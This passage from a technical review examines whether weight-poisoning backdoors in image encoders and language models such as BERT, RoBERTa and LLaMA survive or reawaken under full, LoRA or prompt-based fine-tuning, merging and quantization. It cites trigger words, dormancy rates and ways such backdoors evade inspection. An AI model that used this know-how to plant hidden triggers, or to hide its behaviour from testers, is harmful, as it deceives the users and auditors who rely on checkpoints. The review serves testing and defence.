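*Poison-then-Hide* tests this more directly on image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers for a later classifier. It compares versions of a ResNet-50 saved at several points during poisoning, which had about equally strong backdoors but different accuracy on ordinary aerial photographs. The more accurate versions tended to have more effective backdoors after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. This fits the curvature model, since fine-tuning has less to change in an encoder that already does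 the user's task well.

In the comparison with older attacks, too, the most accurate encoder kept the most attack success after fine-tuning. Three attacks produced encoders whose triggers worked on more than 97% of images. The encoder that classified 92% of ordinary images correctly still had 87% attack success after fine-tuning. The other two classified only 3% and 8% correctly, and their attack success fell to 22% and 7%. High accuracy isn't enough, though. For another older attack, more accurate versions had slightly lower attack success after fine-tuning, and it never reached 20%.

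### Fine-tuning that leaves most weights alone

All of this assumes that the user trains every weight, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Parameter-efficient methods train only a small number of parameters. LoRA freezes the checkpoint's own weights and trains small added matrices. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning v1 train a few vectors that the model takes as input along with the text, and P-tuning v2 has more trainable parameters. In the curvature model, a frozen weight has a learning rate of zero and keeps its whole shift. The added parameters could learn to counteract the backdoor, but clean data provide little training signal for that.

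To measure the effect, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, poisoned BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B with three kinds of trigger: the rare word "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" and a particular sentence structure. Every backdoor worked on more than 95% of triggered inputs before fine-tuning. The next table gives attack success on SST-2 film reviews after clean fine-tuning, when the attacker had only a proxy dataset.

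| Model and trigger | All weights (%) | LoRA (%) | Prompt-tuning (%) | P-tuning v1 (%) | P-tuning v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 77.63 | 99.70 | 98.78 | 99.30 | 98.31 |
| BERT, sentence | 68.24 | 100 | 99.78 | 99.26 | 95.85 |
| BERT, structure | 67.88 | 79.32 | 91.32 | 88.03 | 80.78 |
| RoBERTa, word | 13.75 | 99.74 | 100 | 99.96 | 43.78 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.35 | 87.09 | 97.76 | 98.64 | 66.30 |
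| RoBERTa, structure | 58.45 | 71.10 | 80.60 | 72.71 | 66.41 |
| LLaMA, word | 33.66 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.19 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| LLaMA, structure | 47.19 | 70.85 | 95.05 | 87.02 | |

In LLaMA, fine-tuning all the weights cut the sentence trigger's success rate to 14%, while LoRA left it at 100%. Users can't detect the backdoor from clean accuracy, which under LoRA stayed within a point of an unpoisoned model's in all nine cases. Zhao and colleagues attribute the backdoor's weaker results under P-tuning v2 to that method's larger number of trainable parameters, which make the backdoor easier to overwrite.

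They repeated the test on customer reviews and on CoLA, a set of sentences that a model labels as grammatical or not. Across the three datasets, LoRA preserved more of the backdoor than full fine-tuning in 23 of 27 comparisons, the same amount in three and less in one.

On CoLA, the word and sentence triggers also survived full fine-tuning, with success rates of 98% to 100%. These figures probably overstate persistence, because the attacker's target class was label 0, which means "ungrammatical" in the standard version of CoLA. Inserting "mn" or a stray sentence makes a text ungrammatical, so a clean model might well give the same answer. The paper reports no rate for clean models.

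Persistence under full fine-tuning also depended on the attacker's data. The sentence trigger in LLaMA kept a 99.67% success rate when the attacker had the user's own SST-2 data, compared with 14.19% when the attacker had a proxy. The curvature model predicts this difference if the attacker's data and the user's data make different directions flat. But the success rate of the word trigger in BERT was lower with the user's data (45.80%) than with the proxy (77.63%), so having the user's data doesn't always help the attacker.

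Zhao and colleagues use the backdoor's persistence to detect triggered inputs. They train a second copy of the suspect model on randomly labelled examples, using a parameter-efficient method. The link between trigger and label survives this training, so the copy's confidence falls on ordinary inputs but stays high on triggered ones. A filter then rejects any input on which the copy's confidence is too high. Under LoRA, this cut the success rate of the word-trigger attack on LLaMA from 100% to zero and lowered accuracy by about one point. It was much less effective against sentence-structure triggers, which still worked 29% of the time under LoRA and 50% under prompt-tuning.

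### Which layers fine-tuning changes

In their 2021 work on layerwise poisoning, Li and colleagues concluded that full fine-tuning mostly changes BERT's upper layers and leaves the lower ones nearly unchanged. They fine-tuned a model with a backdoor in every layer, then made a prediction from each layer's internal state. The lower layers still responded to the trigger, and the backdoor had faded only in the top few.

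A second test compared each layer's internal state for the trigger "cf" with its state for a meaningless word that the attacker had not used. In a model poisoned with RIPPLe, the two states were nearly the same in the lower layers, which suggests that the backdoor was in the upper layers. In the model with layerwise poisoning, the states differed from the first layers onwards.

Both tests examine the model's internal states rather than its weights, so they support the conclusion only indirectly, and they cover one model and one task. Still, the finding explains why the layerwise attack lasted longer at a high learning rate, and it adds a reason for persistence that the curvature model omits.

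The attacker could sometimes gain persistence without losing clean accuracy. When Li and colleagues prepared the attack with IMDb reviews and fine-tuned on SST-2, the layerwise backdoor worked on 51.0% of triggered inputs, against 16.0% for RIPPLe and 14.4% for plain poisoning. Clean accuracy was 90.4% or 90.5% for all three. With the datasets swapped, the success rate was only 15.0% even for the layerwise attack, compared with 8.6% for a clean model. Putting ten triggers in each review raised the rate to 55.7%.

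In Li and colleagues' tests, hiding triggers from a vocabulary scan affected persistence differently depending on the task. Replacing single-word triggers with two-word ones lowered attack success after fine-tuning in all four sentiment tests, by between one and nine percentage points. It raised attack success in all four spam tests, for example from 48.4% to 72.4% when both attacker and user had the Enron emails. Li and colleagues suggest that learning to connect two words creates a link that fine-tuning doesn't easily erase.

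### Larger language models

Recent results on larger language models are just as mixed. Clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated Cui and colleagues' ordinary trigger, but not the triggers they had optimised for persistence. BadEdit's direct edits also mostly survived.

How well a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on what it has to output. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) examines backdoors that make a model output a fixed text exactly, such as a hard-coded key of up to 100 characters, and finds that benign fine-tuning weakens the attacker's control. If fine-tuning left each of 100 characters with a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole key would be correct only 37% of the time. A backdoor that only has to switch a label or a refusal can tolerate much more damage.

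### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

With backdoors that stay dormant until the user fine-tunes the model, stealth before fine-tuning and success afterwards are both explicit aims.

In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, Shin and Park (2024) plant a backdoor in an image classifier, suppress it, and rely on the user's training to undo the suppression. They call this a deferred backdoor. They tested two kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10 photographs: a small fixed pattern of pixels and a nearly invisible change that differs from image to image.

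| Model and trigger | Attack success when planted (%) | After suppression (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, fixed pattern | 97.09 | 0.07 | 94.07 |
| ResNet-18, invisible | 99.98 | 0.27 | 84.65 |
| VGG16, fixed pattern | 96.65 | 0.04 | 93.23 |
| VGG16, invisible | 99.69 | 0.60 | 48.54 |
| EfficientNet-B0, fixed pattern | 97.35 | 0.49 | 86.13 |
| EfficientNet-B0, invisible | 99.80 | 0.38 | 58.17 |

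Suppression changed clean accuracy by at most slightly more than one percentage point. An inspector who tried the exact trigger on the suppressed models would have seen it fail more than 99% of the time. Most of the seven detection and repair methods that Shin and Park tried on a suppressed model also did badly.

Reactivation was less reliable when the user trained more of the model. In some runs with VGG16 and EfficientNet, training additional layers left attack success below 10%. A repair that prunes inactive neurons before fine-tuning left attack success at around 40% on CIFAR-10 but close to zero on Tiny ImageNet. All the tests were on images.

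*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) presents FAB, the attack on language models that simulates the user's fine-tuning in advance. Its main tests use no input trigger, so they study dormant behaviours rather than backdoors in the strict sense, although an appendix describes a version that responds to a keyword. In one test, fine-tuning was supposed to make the model mention "McDonald" in its answers.

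| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-1B (%) | Phi-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| general instructions | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| programming | 11.3 | 47.2 |
| mathematics | 27.5 | 65.3 |
| medical questions | 48.3 | 43.8 |

The general instructions train the model to give ordinary answers, which works directly against the planted behaviour. In another test, where the attack removed safeguards, a poisoned 3-billion-weight Llama model gave harmful answers to 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 89.9% after training on programming examples. The same training also raised a clean model's rate from 4.4% to 42.7%, so a tester should compare the result with a clean model given the same fine-tuning.

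Gloaguen and colleagues describe FAB as robust to the user's choices, including LoRA and the learning rate. Their results support this for the length of training but hardly for LoRA or the learning rate. With medical questions, the smaller Llama mentioned "McDonald" in 43.6% of answers on average under standard settings and in 31.1% after five times as many steps. The share was 8.8% with LoRA, 0.6% with double the learning rate, and 4.8% with a fifth of it. LoRA had the opposite effect on ordinary backdoors. It changes the model less, which protects a backdoor that already works but may not be enough to activate a dormant one.

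FAB also lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llama's score from 68.5% to 56.4% on the GSM8K mathematics problems and from 56.7% to 42.7% on a programming test. The 12-point loss on GSM8K is far too large to be due to chance, and anyone who knew the original score would notice it, although Gloaguen and colleagues say that performance remains close to the original.

The backdoors in the image encoders of *Poison-then-Hide* have to survive a larger change of task. In the main test with aerial photographs, the trigger was meant to make a ResNet-50 classify images as parking lots. It succeeded on 0.01% of images in the published encoder and on 87.05% after the user had fine-tuned every layer. The low rate before fine-tuning is weak evidence of stealth, because the encoder then classified only 2.09% of photographs without the trigger correctly, about the same as random guessing among 45 classes.

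The attacker must anticipate both the type of task and the class to target. When the user fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on a different collection of aerial photographs, the trigger still made the model classify 87% of the other images as parking lots, but the rates for two newer encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, were 49% and 40%. A trigger that flipped 45.22% of photographed house-number digits flipped only 0.04% of handwritten digits after the user had trained on handwriting, although the model classified handwritten digits with 99.39% accuracy. The backdoor can also disappear if the user's data includes most of the attacker's poisoned images with correct labels. Training a small part of the model with LoRA was enough to activate the backdoor in a single run, where the trigger worked on 55% of images.

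*Dormant Backdoor* describes an attack that fine-tuning activates without any prior knowledge of the user's task, which would remove the main restriction on *Poison-then-Hide*.

Changes other than fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) built language models whose backdoor activates when the user quantizes the model, prunes it or merges it with another. The trigger was a short phrase that made the model answer in Chinese. In an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, it never worked on the published checkpoint but worked on 78% to 96% of prompts after 4-bit quantization, depending on the format. Testing the trigger on the published checkpoint would therefore miss the backdoor, but comparing capabilities could expose it, because the poisoned model kept on average only 91% of the original's benchmark scores. A 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model kept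 97%. In a preliminary experiment with a model built to insert a brand name, benign fine-tuning could also activate the behaviour instead of removing it.

### When to test

A clean test result on a downloaded checkpoint applies only to those exact weights. Anyone who then fine-tunes, merges or quantizes the checkpoint should test the version they will run. Testing the original download is still worthwhile because it catches ordinary backdoors before the user spends money on training, and it can expose some dormant ones through lower benchmark scores.

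A team that approves one checkpoint for many users can't test every later use, but it can fine-tune disposable copies. It should use several kinds of data, because with FAB, a trial on general instructions would have revealed nothing, while one on medical questions would have exposed the planted advertising in almost half of the answers. The trials can be short, since Gloaguen and colleagues found that the behaviour emerged within a few hundred steps. They also suggest provoking it with less compute by quantizing the model or adding random noise to its weights.

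Repaired models also need a second test after further fine-tuning, because a model that passes inspection right after the repair may still contain a backdoor that more training can revive. Pruning a fine-tuned *Poison-then-Hide* model reduced attack success to 20%, but it also reduced accuracy from 93% to 62%. More clean training restored the accuracy and raised attack success back to 48%. Another repair cut attack success below 4% in every case, but further fine-tuning brought it back to 47% in the worst case.

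Waiting until after fine-tuning doesn't reveal an unknown trigger. FAB's advertising appears in ordinary answers, but a reactivated backdoor still responds only to its trigger, so the user has to search for that trigger. Neural Cleanse flagged one of five fine-tuned *Poison-then-Hide* models and did not list the attacker's class among the five classes it found most suspicious. A detector designed for CLIP encoders flagged all five attacked CLIP models, and its repair cut attack success to about 2% while keeping 95% accuracy.
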